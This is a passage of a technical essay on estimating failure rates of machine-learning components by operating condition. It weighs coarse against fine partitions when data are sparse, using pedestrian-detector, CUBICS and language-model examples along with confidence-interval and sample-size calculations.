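# Coarse and fine operating-condition partitions when failure data per condition are sparse

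## Operating conditions, cells and error rates

Reliability assessment by operating condition means estimating how often a system fails in each circumstance in which people use it, such as rain or darkness, instead of giving one figure for all of them. It is important for machine-learning components, which learn their behaviour from training examples rather than programmed rules. However carefully they are trained, they get some inputs wrong, and their error rates tend to change with the circumstances. Anyone who reports these rates must first decide how finely to divide the circumstances. A fine division describes each circumstance closely but leaves few test results for each, while a coarse one provides plenty of results for each figure but combines different circumstances in it.

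*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes a simulated car when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In SMIRK, a radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether each object is a pedestrian. The hazard analysis found that the car may brake for something that is not a pedestrian or miss a pedestrian. To limit the second hazard, the safety case requires the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres when they are less than four seconds from collision.

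Borg and colleagues chose that ceiling for a deliberately limited setting, rural roads in a simulator. A detector on public roads has to work in rain, in low sun and on unlit streets, and a single miss rate for it means little without the conditions under which it holds. Suppose a detector misses exactly 7% of pedestrians in tests. It may miss 7% at any hour, or it may miss 4% by day and 34% by night (invented figures) if one encounter in ten happens after dark. A safety assessor who sees only the 7% cannot tell these cases apart.

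### Demands, conditions and cells

A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must give an output that can be right or wrong. How much input counts as one demand is a choice. Besides the 7% ceiling, Borg and colleagues require that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images taken at ten images a second, the network misses any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. One demand is then half a second of video, which would be five demands if each image counted separately. A failure rate per run therefore cannot be used as a failure rate per image, or the reverse.

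An *operating condition* is a feature of the situation in which the component works, such as weather, lighting, road type or kind of input. The *operational design domain* is the full set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. A *cell* is one combination of condition values, such as fog at dusk, with a stated error rate. A *partition* divides the operational design domain into cells that do not overlap and together cover it. A partition is coarse if it has few cells and fine if it has many.

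Cells usually come from crossing conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a framework for estimating failure rates from field data, crosses rain (yes or no) with wind (low or high) to get four cells, and adding day and night gives eight. Three kinds each of weather, lighting and road give 27 cells, one of which is fog at dusk on a country road. Continuous conditions first have to be divided into ranges. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), which describes the surroundings of automated trains, divides the length and curvature of a stretch of track into ranges such as "short" and "very short". Two stretches that fall into the same ranges then count as the same situation.

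Many lists of difficult conditions are not partitions. For a test of pedestrian detection, Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tagged 1,000 images from a driving dataset with labels such as night, glare, crowd, small pedestrian and pedestrian near a vehicle. An image can carry several labels or none. The label counts add up to 502, but only 366 images carry any label, so the labels overlap and leave out most of the images. Such labels are useful for finding failures, which was Hüger's purpose, but an overall error rate cannot be calculated by summing over them.

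### The weighted sum

For a partition the sum exists, and it is simple. Number the cells from 1 to $m$. Let $w_i$ be the share of real-world demands that fall in cell $i$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the *cell failure rate*, the probability that a demand drawn from that cell ends in failure. The shares add up to 1, and together they form the *operational profile*. The *overall failure rate* $\lambda$ is

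$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \lambda_i .$$

The chance that the next demand lands in cell $i$ and fails there is $w_i\lambda_i$. Each demand falls into exactly one cell, so adding these chances counts every failure once. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, derive the same sum from an integral over all possible inputs that weights each input by the chance that it comes next. Dividing the input space into cells turns the integral into the sum. Their cells are regions of the input space rather than named conditions such as fog or dusk. In a toy problem, they divide a square of two-number inputs into 62,500 small squares. The failure rate weighted by the profile was 0.49%, against 0.30% for a plain average over the squares, so on the whole the classifier did worse where inputs arrive more often.

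Wiesbrock has an example with only two cells. A classifier tells dogs from cats and fails on 15% of dogs and 5% of cats. Its maker has promised a German customer at most 10% failures, and two testers check the promise with 1,000 images each. With 100 dogs and 900 cats a tester should find about 6% failures, and with 900 dogs and 100 cats about 14%, so one tester passes the classifier and the other rejects it. Germany has roughly three dogs to every four cats, which gives

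$$\tfrac{3}{7}\cdot 15\% + \tfrac{4}{7}\cdot 5\% \approx 9.3\% .$$

The cell rates are the same in all three calculations. Either tester could have reached the German figure by weighting the two results correctly.

The same calculation gives the invented pedestrian detector an overall failure rate of $0.9 \cdot 4\% + 0.1 \cdot 34\% = 7\%$. If the share of encounters after dark rises from a tenth to a fifth, the overall rate becomes 10% and exceeds the ceiling, with no change to the software. The overall failure rate therefore depends on how the component is used as well as on the component itself.

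For language models, the cells are kinds of task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a model's use with four public sets of test questions, two for coding and two for what it calls reasoning. A demand is one task, and each task ran in a fresh session so that no earlier answer could affect it. One of the four models tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. Its observed failures combine as follows, using the paper's weights.

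| Kind of task | Share of demands | Observed failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python exercises | 3.0% | 55.0% | 1.7% |
| Data-science problems in Python | 11.9% | 50.7% | 6.0% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 41.1% | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 44.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| All tasks | 100% | | 18.8% |

The shares in the table are the relative sizes of the four question sets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that these are a stand-in for real usage data, so the 18.8% doesn't describe any real group of users. Equal weights would give 32.9%, and a user who brings only coding tasks, in the same proportions as in the table, would see about 52%.

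Tasks can be divided by criteria other than school subject. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, study a program that uses language models to read a chemical substance's official hazard statements off a web page. They use two cells, substances with one hazard statement and substances with two or more, and assume a profile of 20% and 80%. The smallest of their three models made no errors in 20 runs on the first cell and 30 errors in 70 runs on the second, so the division separates easy demands from hard ones. However, the team point out that the number of hazard statements is part of the correct answer, so nobody can sort an incoming substance into its cell before knowing that answer. Estimating the profile from a log of real use would require a feature of the input, and they suggest the size of the molecule. Driving conditions such as fog and dusk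 can be used as cells without this problem if the car can recognise them.

### From cell rates to a safety argument

An error rate enters a safety argument through a model of how single failures lead to an accident. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back through logic gates to basic events. Dong and colleagues include the machine-learning component's misclassifications among those basic events, then calculate how reliable the component must be from the accident probability that society will tolerate. An event tree works forwards from an event such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and branches wherever things can go well or badly. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each of which must be conditional on everything earlier on the path. If the path includes darkness, the miss rate must be the miss rate in darkness.

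The overall rate does most damage in this calculation when one condition worsens two branches at once. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. But drivers also see less at night. Suppose the driver fails to brake in time in 5% of encounters by day and 30% by night, and that within each lighting condition the driver's failures are independent of the detector's. With the miss rates of 4% and 34% from before, both fail in

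$$0.9 \cdot 0.04 \cdot 0.05 + 0.1 \cdot 0.34 \cdot 0.30 = 1.2\%$$

of encounters. The overall rates are 7% for the detector and 7.5% for the driver, and multiplying them gives about 0.5%, less than half the true figure. Tunctürk and colleagues face the same issue when three language models vote on an answer. They work out the probability that the vote fails separately in each cell and apply the operational profile only at the end.

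### What a partition is for

Working cell by cell assumes that a single failure rate can describe each cell. Herd and colleagues, who tried their framework on a person detector with driving images from the BDD100K dataset, treat the failure rate within each cell as roughly constant. Tunctürk and colleagues ask for cells whose demands are *exchangeable* in difficulty, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests one demand will be harder than another. A cell is *homogeneous* if no known feature still separates its harder demands from its easier ones. Wiesbrock's stopping rule is to keep splitting until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples from a cell. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically, and recommends simply making the partition as fine as possible.

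However, every split divides the same test results among more cells. Only two of Hüger's 1,000 images are labeled as night or low light. No method can estimate a useful miss rate from two images alone, and a further split into lit and unlit streets would leave at best one image in each cell. A cell is *sparse* when it has so few tests or failures that its own data leave the failure rate very uncertain. More recordings would help, but their cost grows with the number of cells. How much sparsity matters depends on which of three questions the partition is used to answer.

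Wiesbrock's advice is sound when the question is the overall failure rate, which a company selling a general-purpose language model might want. The cells serve to get the mixture of test cases right, and a tester who draws cases according to the profile does not need to fill every cell. Rare cells also have a limited effect on the total. If night makes up 0.2% of demands, it adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, even if the detector misses every pedestrian in the dark. That is negligible next to a ceiling of 7%, but not next to a target of one failure in ten thousand.

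Some people may need the error rate in one specific condition. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a Python developer, who cares about the model's performance on Python tasks and not its average over law and literature. ISO 21448, the standard for road vehicles that deals with hazards from a function's own limitations, likewise asks developers to evaluate how the system responds to specific conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour. The weights given to different conditions don't affect the rate within any one of them. The night-time error rate matters to a pedestrian who is out at night, however rare night driving is, and the evidence for it has to come from night-time tests or from a defensible inference from other conditions.

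The most demanding question is whether a system meets its performance target in the worst condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of detectors for laser-scanner data, requires the target to hold under every condition of the operational design domain, and therefore in the worst cell. The study concerns the detector's acceptance threshold, which engineers choose on recordings from one condition and use unchanged in another. They then need a statistical test of whether the target still holds there. The number of independent images or sequences needed to show that it does sets the minimum amount of data to record for each condition, including rare ones.

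Splitting a cell can also raise the worst-cell rate, though it leaves the overall rate unchanged. The old cell's rate is the weighted average of the new cells' rates, so the overall rate stays the same and at least one new cell is as bad as the old one or worse. The worst-cell rate therefore cannot fall. If the detector's nights divide evenly into lit streets with 14% misses and unlit streets with 54%, the overall rate is still 7%, but the worst-cell rate rises from 34% to 54%. For a component that always gives the same output to the same input, the finest partition has one input per cell. Each cell's failure rate is then either 0 or 100%, so a single failing input makes the worst-cell rate 100%. A target that must hold under every condition is therefore undefined without a list of those conditions.

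## What an average over conditions hides

A cell in a partition of operating conditions can be as broad as "night" or as narrow as "unlit street, rain, pedestrian far away". Narrower cells can be useful because a broad one may mix easy demands with hard ones, so that its failure rate describes neither group.

### Homogeneity, independence and stability

A homogeneous cell contains no such mixture. To make this exact, take cell $i$ with failure rate $\lambda_i$, and let $F$ be any known feature of a demand, such as the distance to the pedestrian, or any combination of such features. The cell is homogeneous if

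$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{cell } i,\ F = f) = \lambda_i$$

for every such $F$ and every value $f$ that occurs in the cell. Learning more about a demand then doesn't change the estimate of how likely it is to fail. The word "known" matters here, because a cell can be homogeneous with respect to distance and lighting but not with respect to a feature that nobody recorded. For language-model agents, Tunctürk and colleagues suggest the type of task, the difficulty of the input and the availability of evidence as features to check.

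Independence is a property of the tests, not of the cell. Two trials are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Suppose a tester films 50 pedestrians on identical unlit streets and takes 20 frames of each. The cell may be homogeneous, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss him in the next, so the 1,000 frames may amount to little more than 50 trials. Conversely, a tester who draws night-time demands at random from both lit and unlit streets gets independent trials from a cell that is not homogeneous. Each draw fails with probability $\lambda_i$ whatever the mixture, so the share of failures is a sound estimate of the cell's average failure rate, but not of the rate on either kind of street.

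Samples in real datasets are often somewhat dependent. Each image in the BDD100K driving dataset comes from a different video, but Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, found that up to 48 images share the same first part of their file name, and they treat each such group as one independent unit. Their 2,582 test images of city streets at night form only 1,738 groups.

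Stability means that a cell's failure rate is the same in use as it was in the test. A software update or a scratched lens can change the rate in any cell, but the rate in a mixed cell also changes with the mixture, just as the overall rate changes with the operational profile. For example, the invented detector has a miss rate of 14% on lit streets and 54% on unlit ones. If a town switches off some of its lamps, and the share of night-time encounters on unlit streets rises from half to three quarters, the night-time miss rate rises from 34% to 44%.

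Herd and colleagues rely on all of these properties when they treat the trials in a cell as exchangeable, with a single failure rate. They concede that stability is doubtful, because performance can drift and their CUBICS framework weights old and new observations equally.

### The argument for fine cells

The case for splitting conditions further has three premises: failure rates differ between conditions, people who use a system or are near it encounter it in particular conditions rather than an average of them, and a low failure rate in common conditions should not offset a high one in a rare condition. Anyone who accepts these premises should want a separate failure rate, with its own limit, for each condition that matters.

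Traffic data support the claim that rates differ. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles across Diverse Driving Contexts*, by Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues, combined nine years of crash reports for 12.4 miles of the Pacific Coast Highway in Torrance, California, with data on how often drivers make each manoeuvre there. On average, human drivers crashed 0.78 times per million left turns. The rate was 6.7 per million at Diamond Street and 0.17 at Hawthorne Boulevard, a ratio of about 40. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even though some intersections will always look bad by luck if enough are compared. At the measured traffic, drivers made about 3.1 million left turns at Diamond Street in those nine years. The average rate would have produced two or three crashes there, while the estimated rate implies about 21.

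Conditions with different names may affect a component in the same way. Becker and colleagues applied 17 artificial degradations, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to photographs of people and recorded how one detector's hits and false alarms changed with its confidence threshold. The resulting curves differed by an average of 0.009 between separate sets of photographs with the same degradation and by 0.13 between degradations, so the effects were repeatable. But whether two degradations belonged to the same family hardly predicted whether they affected the detector similarly. Rates do differ between conditions, but grouping conditions by name does not necessarily group them by difficulty, so each split needs its own evidence.

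A person's risk on a single trip depends on the conditions of that trip, not on the average over all conditions. Shetty and colleagues estimate a crash probability of 6.8 per million for a short route that begins with the left turn at Diamond Street, and that turn accounts for 6.7 of it. Using the average risk of a left turn instead would understate this turn's risk more than eightfold. Over a lifetime of trips, the average describes a person's risk only if those trips resemble the operational profile. It would not describe the risk of a night-shift worker who always walks home before dawn.

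The total is also the right figure for some people. Shetty and colleagues point out that traffic planners usually rank intersections by the number of crashes because they want to reduce the total. The operator of a self-driving fleet cares more about the probability of a crash on each manoeuvre. Both rankings are valid, though they classify some of the Torrance intersections differently.

Test results cannot settle whether a good record in common conditions should offset a bad one in a rare condition. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that it should not. They criticise the standard that an automated vehicle is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than human drivers. They imagine one fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses, and another that cuts pedestrian deaths by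 90% but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. They doubt that the public would accept either, despite the large net reduction in deaths.

Koopman and Widen also make a legal argument, drawn mainly from US law. Courts judge negligence in the particular case, so having saved 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. The US road safety regulator acts mostly through recalls, which address a specific dangerous behaviour or defect rather than a vehicle's total crash rate. The British test is whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Koopman and Widen read both approaches as tests, in practice, of whether the maker should have reduced a particular risk further. They want a vehicle to have a good overall record and each of its behaviours to be free of unreasonable risk.

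Koopman and Widen also present the opposing, utilitarian view that early deployment may be worth some extra deaths now if it eventually prevents many. On this view, a death in fog counts the same as a death in sunshine, and money spent on a rare condition might save more people elsewhere. They reply that the promised benefits are uncertain while the added risk falls on people now. This is a good reply to hopes about the future, but a weaker one to solid evidence that total deaths are lower today. Against such evidence, they can offer only the law, fairness to vulnerable groups and a prediction about public acceptance. Whether to allow offsetting is a value judgement, and a safety case should state which judgement it makes.

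The choice also affects testing. When there are too many cells to test, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) proposes ranking them by their share of the operational profile and testing only the largest. This is a sensible way to reduce testing when estimating the overall rate, but it skips the rare conditions, so someone who rejects offsetting cannot use it.

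Rejecting offsetting still leaves open how finely to split the conditions, since with one input per cell every imperfect system would fail. Koopman and Widen's examples concern recognisable groups of people, such as road workers or children, and patterns of loss that a design improvement might prevent. These examples suggest limiting separate targets to cells that people can recognise and where the developer could reduce losses at reasonable cost.

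### A person detector, cell by cell

CUBICS is a direct attempt to act on this argument. Within each cell it counts successes $r$ and failures $s$, and adds a prior, meaning an assumption made before any tests. The prior has a base rate $a$, the success rate assumed in advance, and a weight $W$, which is the number of trials that the assumption is worth. Herd and colleagues set $W = 2$ and normally $a = 0.5$, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimated success rate $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

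$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r + s + W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r + s + W}.$$

The uncertainty is the prior's share of all the evidence, real and imaginary. It is 1 before any tests and shrinks as trials accumulate.

Herd and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 simulated trials with known failure rates, divided into eight cells by rain, wind and time of day. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed more uncertain in the rare cells. This shows that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, as they did by design in the simulation.

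They then trained a detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K and tested it on the dataset's 10,000 validation images, sorted by weather and time of day. Each person marked in an image counts as one trial, which succeeds if the detector finds the person. The success rate is therefore the detector's *recall*, the share of people present that it finds, and the cell failure rate is one minus the recall.

| Cell | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
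|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, all conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Persons, clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Persons, rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Persons, fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Trucks, fog, night | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The pooled figure is about right for a clear day, seven points too optimistic for a rainy night, and some 40 points too optimistic for fog at dawn or dusk. The single truck has an estimated recall of 0.333, although the detector missed it, because the two imaginary trials outweigh the real one. Herd and colleagues prefer this to reporting a recall of zero. The uncertainty of 0.667 is more useful because it shows that the estimate is unreliable, as a confidence interval would.

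The fog result, 5 out of 22, is far below 65%, but it may come from a single photograph. Becker and colleagues count only one BDD100K validation image labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, and 15 in the training set. If Herd and colleagues used the validation set as they describe, all 22 people were in that one image, and the cell amounts to little more than a single trial of fog. The whole validation set has only 13 foggy images, and *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) rejected them as unrepresentative because there were so few.

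The totals also differ. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) lists 13,262 pedestrians in the validation set, compared with 24,650 persons in CUBICS. Herd and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the number of images behind the 22 is uncertain.

The paper suggests two uses for such a table. Low recall with low uncertainty means the detector needs improvement, while adequate recall with high uncertainty means the cell needs more tests. The paper puts fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although a recall of 0.25 is hardly adequate. Its advice to restrict use in fog or collect more data there is still reasonable.

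To see how much the prior matters, they varied its base rate from 0.1 to 0.9. The estimated recall moved from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days and from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn or dusk. For the lone truck, the same formula gives estimates from 0.07 to 0.60. They did not vary the prior's weight of 2, which determines how many real trials it takes to outweigh the prior.

They also tested the effect of wrong labels by falsely attributing up to half of the clear-day results to snowy nights, which have plenty of data, and to fog at dawn or dusk, which has almost none. The snowy-night estimate rose moderately, while the fog estimate changed visibly even when few results were mislabeled. Based on the counts in the table, moving 1% of the clear-day trials, about 42, into the fog cell raises its estimated recall from 0.25 to 0.51.

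Herd and colleagues' own formula gives an overconfident result for the sparse cell, although they conclude that mislabelling mostly blurs the differences between cells and does not produce overconfident results. The formula counts the 42 false trials as evidence, so the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 while the estimate becomes less accurate.

Label errors of this size are realistic. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that several BDD100K images labelled as rainy show clear or cloudy weather, so the rainy ones had to be picked out by hand. In use, a vehicle would have to recognise the conditions itself. *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports an average accuracy of only about 50 to 60% for a neural network that assigned the weather and scene labels. CUBICS allows for uncertainty by dividing each result among the possible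 cells, so a failure judged 80% likely to belong to one cell and 20% to another adds 0.8 and 0.2 to their failure counts. But if the vehicle wrongly gives every clear-day trial a 1% chance of being in fog, the fog cell again receives the equivalent of 42 clear-day trials.

### Where the factor of 21 comes from

Herd and colleagues also combine the cells into one overall estimate, weighting each cell by how often its condition occurs. The recall is 0.653, the same as the pooled figure, but the uncertainty is 0.00174 instead of 0.000081, about 21 times as large. They conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident because it hides uncertainty that the combined estimate includes, both from sparse cells and from doubt about how often each condition occurs.

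Most of the factor has a simpler source. Let $K$ be the number of cells, $n_i$ the number of trials in cell $i$, and $N$ the total. If the weights are the observed shares $n_i/N$, and one leaves aside the doubt about those shares, the combined uncertainty is roughly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{2}{n_i+2} \approx \frac{2K}{N},$$

while the pooled uncertainty is about $2/N$. The ratio is therefore close to $K$. Each cell brings its own two imaginary trials, and the combined estimate contains all of them.

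This calculation doesn't use the failures. Randomly splitting the trials into the same number of equally large groups would give a similar ratio, even though random groups don't differ in difficulty. The sparse cells also don't contribute much more than the others. Fog at dawn or dusk has an uncertainty of 0.083 but a weight of only 22 in 24,650, so it adds 0.00007 to the total, while clear daytime adds 0.00008.

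Herd and colleagues do not state how many cells they used. Becker and colleagues count 24 combinations of weather and time of day in the validation images, if "undefined" counts as a value. Cells with only a few trials add less than a full unit to the ratio, so rarer objects should have lower ratios. The published ratios do rise with the number of trials, from 15.2 for bicycles to 21.0 for trucks, 21.4 for persons and 24.6 for cars.

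The combined estimate is as uncertain as one from about 1,150 trials, although 24,650 went into it. Its standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, against 0.3 for the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate's standard deviation may well be too small, because people in the same photograph are not independent trials, but splitting the data into more cells doesn't measure that dependence. The CUBICS findings are in the separate rows of the table, and the factor of 21 adds no information to them.

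### Dark clothing at night

The rainy-night row may itself be an average. Herd and colleagues note that failures may cluster in conditions their cells don't distinguish, such as dark clothing at night. Suppose that half of the 375 people wore dark clothes, and that the detector found 40% of them and 76% of the others (invented figures). The recall for the whole cell would still be 58%. The argument for fine cells would then apply again within this cell, because the detector would miss people in dark clothes more often, and its better detection of people in pale clothes wouldn't compensate them for that. The same argument could then be made for splitting by distance and by whether a parked car hides part of the body.

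BDD100K has no label for clothing, but assessors can calculate some missing features from the images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adds scores for brightness, clearness and contrast to the dataset's own labels, and marks images as blurred or low in contrast. The dataset's labels cover six kinds of weather, six kinds of scene and three times of day, which makes 108 combinations. The two yes/no marks raise this to 432, so the 10,000 validation images average about 23 per cell, with far fewer in the rare cells. Herd and colleagues expect that with dozens of features, the estimates for many cells would depend almost entirely on the prior. They suggest partial pooling, which uses models that share information between cells.

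A single feature that divides a cell into parts with different failure rates refutes the claim that the cell is homogeneous. Since someone may always record a new feature that does this, testing can never conclusively prove the claim. A safety case can say only that the cell is homogeneous with respect to a stated list of features, as far as the tests could detect.

This limit applies even when a laboratory controls the conditions. *Baselines and a datasheet for the Cerema AWP dataset* (2018) describes 51,302 images of pedestrians in a facility that produces artificial fog and rain. Five people walked through ten combinations of weather and light, each in one light and one dark outfit. Weather, light and clothing give 20 cells with about 2,500 images each. The same five people appear in every cell, so splitting the data further by height or age would require new people rather than more images.

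## What a few failures in a cell can show, and when splitting pays

How much a split weakens the evidence for each cell depends mainly on the number of failures left in it, not on the number of tests. The CUBICS results on people and trucks help show what a small count can still establish, because their cells range from 1,484 misses on clear days to 17 in fog at dawn or dusk and a single missed truck.

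### An interval for a small count

Suppose that a cell has $n$ tests, that $k$ of them end in failure, and that each test fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$. The observed rate $k/n$ is the natural estimate of $p$. A confidence interval adds the range of values for $p$ that fit the observed count reasonably well. The standard exact method, due to Clopper and Pearson, finds the two ends of this range separately. For the upper end $p_U$, one raises $p$ until a count of $k$ or fewer failures has a probability of only 2.5%. For the lower end $p_L$, one lowers $p$ until a count of $k$ or more failures has a probability of only 2.5%:

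$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025 .$$

The lower end is 0 when no test fails, and the upper end is 1 when every test fails. Each end is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however small $n$ is. Intervals based on the normal approximation lose this guarantee at small counts.

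For the 17 misses in 22 in fog, the interval is 55% to 92%. It is wide, but all of it lies above the clear-day miss rate of 35%. If the miss rate for people in fog were also 35%, the chance of 17 or more misses in 22 would be about 6 in 100,000. A sparse cell can therefore show a large effect if the results are independent, which is doubtful for these 22. The missed truck shows almost nothing, since its interval is 2.5% to 100%. On rainy nights, with 157 misses in 375, the interval is 37% to 47%.

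When failures are rare, the standard error of $k/n$ is about $\sqrt{k}/n$, or $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate. The standard error is therefore about 50% of the rate with four failures and about 10% with a hundred, whether they came from a thousand tests or a million.

### Tests without a failure

A safety argument usually needs only the upper end, and it can then put the whole 5% error probability on that side. If no test fails, the sum has one term left, $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$, and so

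$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. A hundred tests without failure support a claim of at most 3%.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of tests that a claim needs. Wiesbrock mentions one misclassification in 10,000 as a rate with which one may well be satisfied. Showing it with 95% confidence takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

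tests without a single failure. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 47,400, and with two failures to about 63,000.

The failure-free test is also hard on good components. One that fails only once in 20,000 demands, twice as good as required, has a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both kinds of mistake, rejecting a good component and accepting a bad one. Let $p_0$ be the highest rate allowed and $p$ the rate that the component really has. A single test result then has a standard deviation of $\sigma_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ at the limit and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at the real rate. The number of tests must satisfy

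$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,\sigma + b\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2 .$$

The factor $a$ depends on the accepted probability of rejecting the good component, and $b$ on the accepted probability of passing one that is at the limit. Both come from the normal distribution, and a probability of 5% gives a factor of 1.645. With $p_0$ at one in 10,000, $p$ at half that and both errors at 5%, the formula gives about 315,000 tests, of which roughly 22 may fail. That is more than ten times the number of tests needed when none may fail.

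Extra assumptions can sometimes replace tests. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, use the score behind each decision instead of only recording whether the decision was right. If the scores of a class follow a normal distribution, their mean and spread determine how often a score lands on the wrong side of the threshold. In a simulation, the estimated upper bound fell from 12.3% with 150 test points to 7.9% with 300. The observed failure rates were 6.0% and 5.3%, so a one-sided 95% bound from the counts alone would be about 10% and 8%. The two bounds don't carry quite the same guarantee, but the score model gave no real improvement here. It should help more when failures are too rare to appear in the test, because it can extrapolate from the scores of correct decisions. But the result then depends on the far tail of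 the distribution, where there are no data to check it. On real breast cancer data, the scores of one of the two classes failed the test for normality.

### How the cells multiply

Each added condition multiplies the number of cells. The table shows what happens to 29,956 failure-free tests when an assessor adds conditions one at a time and spreads the tests evenly across the cells.

| Condition added | Values | Cells | Tests per cell | 95% upper bound in each cell |
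|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 29,956 | 0.01% |
| Weather | 5 | 5 | 5,991 | 0.05% |
| Lighting | 3 | 15 | 1,997 | 0.15% |
| Road type | 4 | 60 | 499 | 0.60% |
| Traffic density | 3 | 180 | 166 | 1.8% |
| Wet or dry surface | 2 | 360 | 83 | 3.5% |

Splitting the tests by five ordinary conditions weakens the claim for each cell by a factor of about 350. To support one failure in 10,000 in every cell, the tester would need 360 times as many tests, or about 10.8 million. The claim about the overall rate stays just as strong if the tests follow the operational profile, but then the tests are not spread evenly, and the rare cells get even fewer than 83 each.

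Wiesbrock's model of railway lines divides a stretch of track into parts, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. With four length classes, four curvature classes and two directions (the model doesn't fix these numbers), one part has 32 variants, and a track of five parts has $32^5$, or about 34 million. Some combinations are physically impossible, and an assessor can rule out others as irrelevant, but the remaining cells outnumber any realistic set of recordings. Wiesbrock expects testers to rely on simulated test cases, since labelling enough real ones takes too long.

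A tester can't always avoid the extra tests by keeping a coarse partition. Wiesbrock describes a detector of people on railway tracks that may miss at most one person in $10^8$. It misses light-skinned people once in $10^{10}$ cases and dark-skinned people twice in $10^8$, so with equal numbers of both it roughly meets the limit on average. Wiesbrock concludes that the developer must prove that the detector meets the limit for each group. Dividing three by the permitted rate gives 300 million tests without failure per group. A detector with the higher miss rate would be expected to fail six times in that many tests and would have only a 0.25% chance of passing.

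### Trials that are not independent

All these numbers assume independent trials, which people in the same photograph are not, because they share its fog, glare and blur. To see what this costs, suppose that the $n$ trials come in groups of $m$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same group. Each trial contributes a variance of $p(1-p)$ to the total number of failures, and each pair within a group adds a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Counted this way, the variance of the observed rate is

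$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr], \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. It equals $n$ when $\rho = 0$ and the number of groups when $\rho = 1$. A thousand frames that show 50 pedestrians 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.9, count as 55 trials.

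If the 22 people in fog whom Herd and colleagues count separately all stood in one photograph, a correlation of 0.3 between their results would make them equivalent to about three independent trials, and the interval from three trials includes the clear-day miss rate. Nobody can estimate the correlation from this cell, since that requires at least several photographs. Nor can anyone estimate it from a cell without failures, because identical results don't show how strongly they depend on one another. The estimate then has to come from better-tested cells. If the 83 failure-free tests per cell came from images with eight people each and the correlation were 0.5, the effective number of tests would be about 18, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3.5% to about 15%.

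Tests of language-model agents often contain a similar dependence, because testers run the same task many times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, model it as two rounds of chance. A tester first draws $M$ tasks from a large population, each with its own success probability $\rho_i$ for the given agent, and then runs each task $N$ times. The variance of the average success rate is

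$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right),$$

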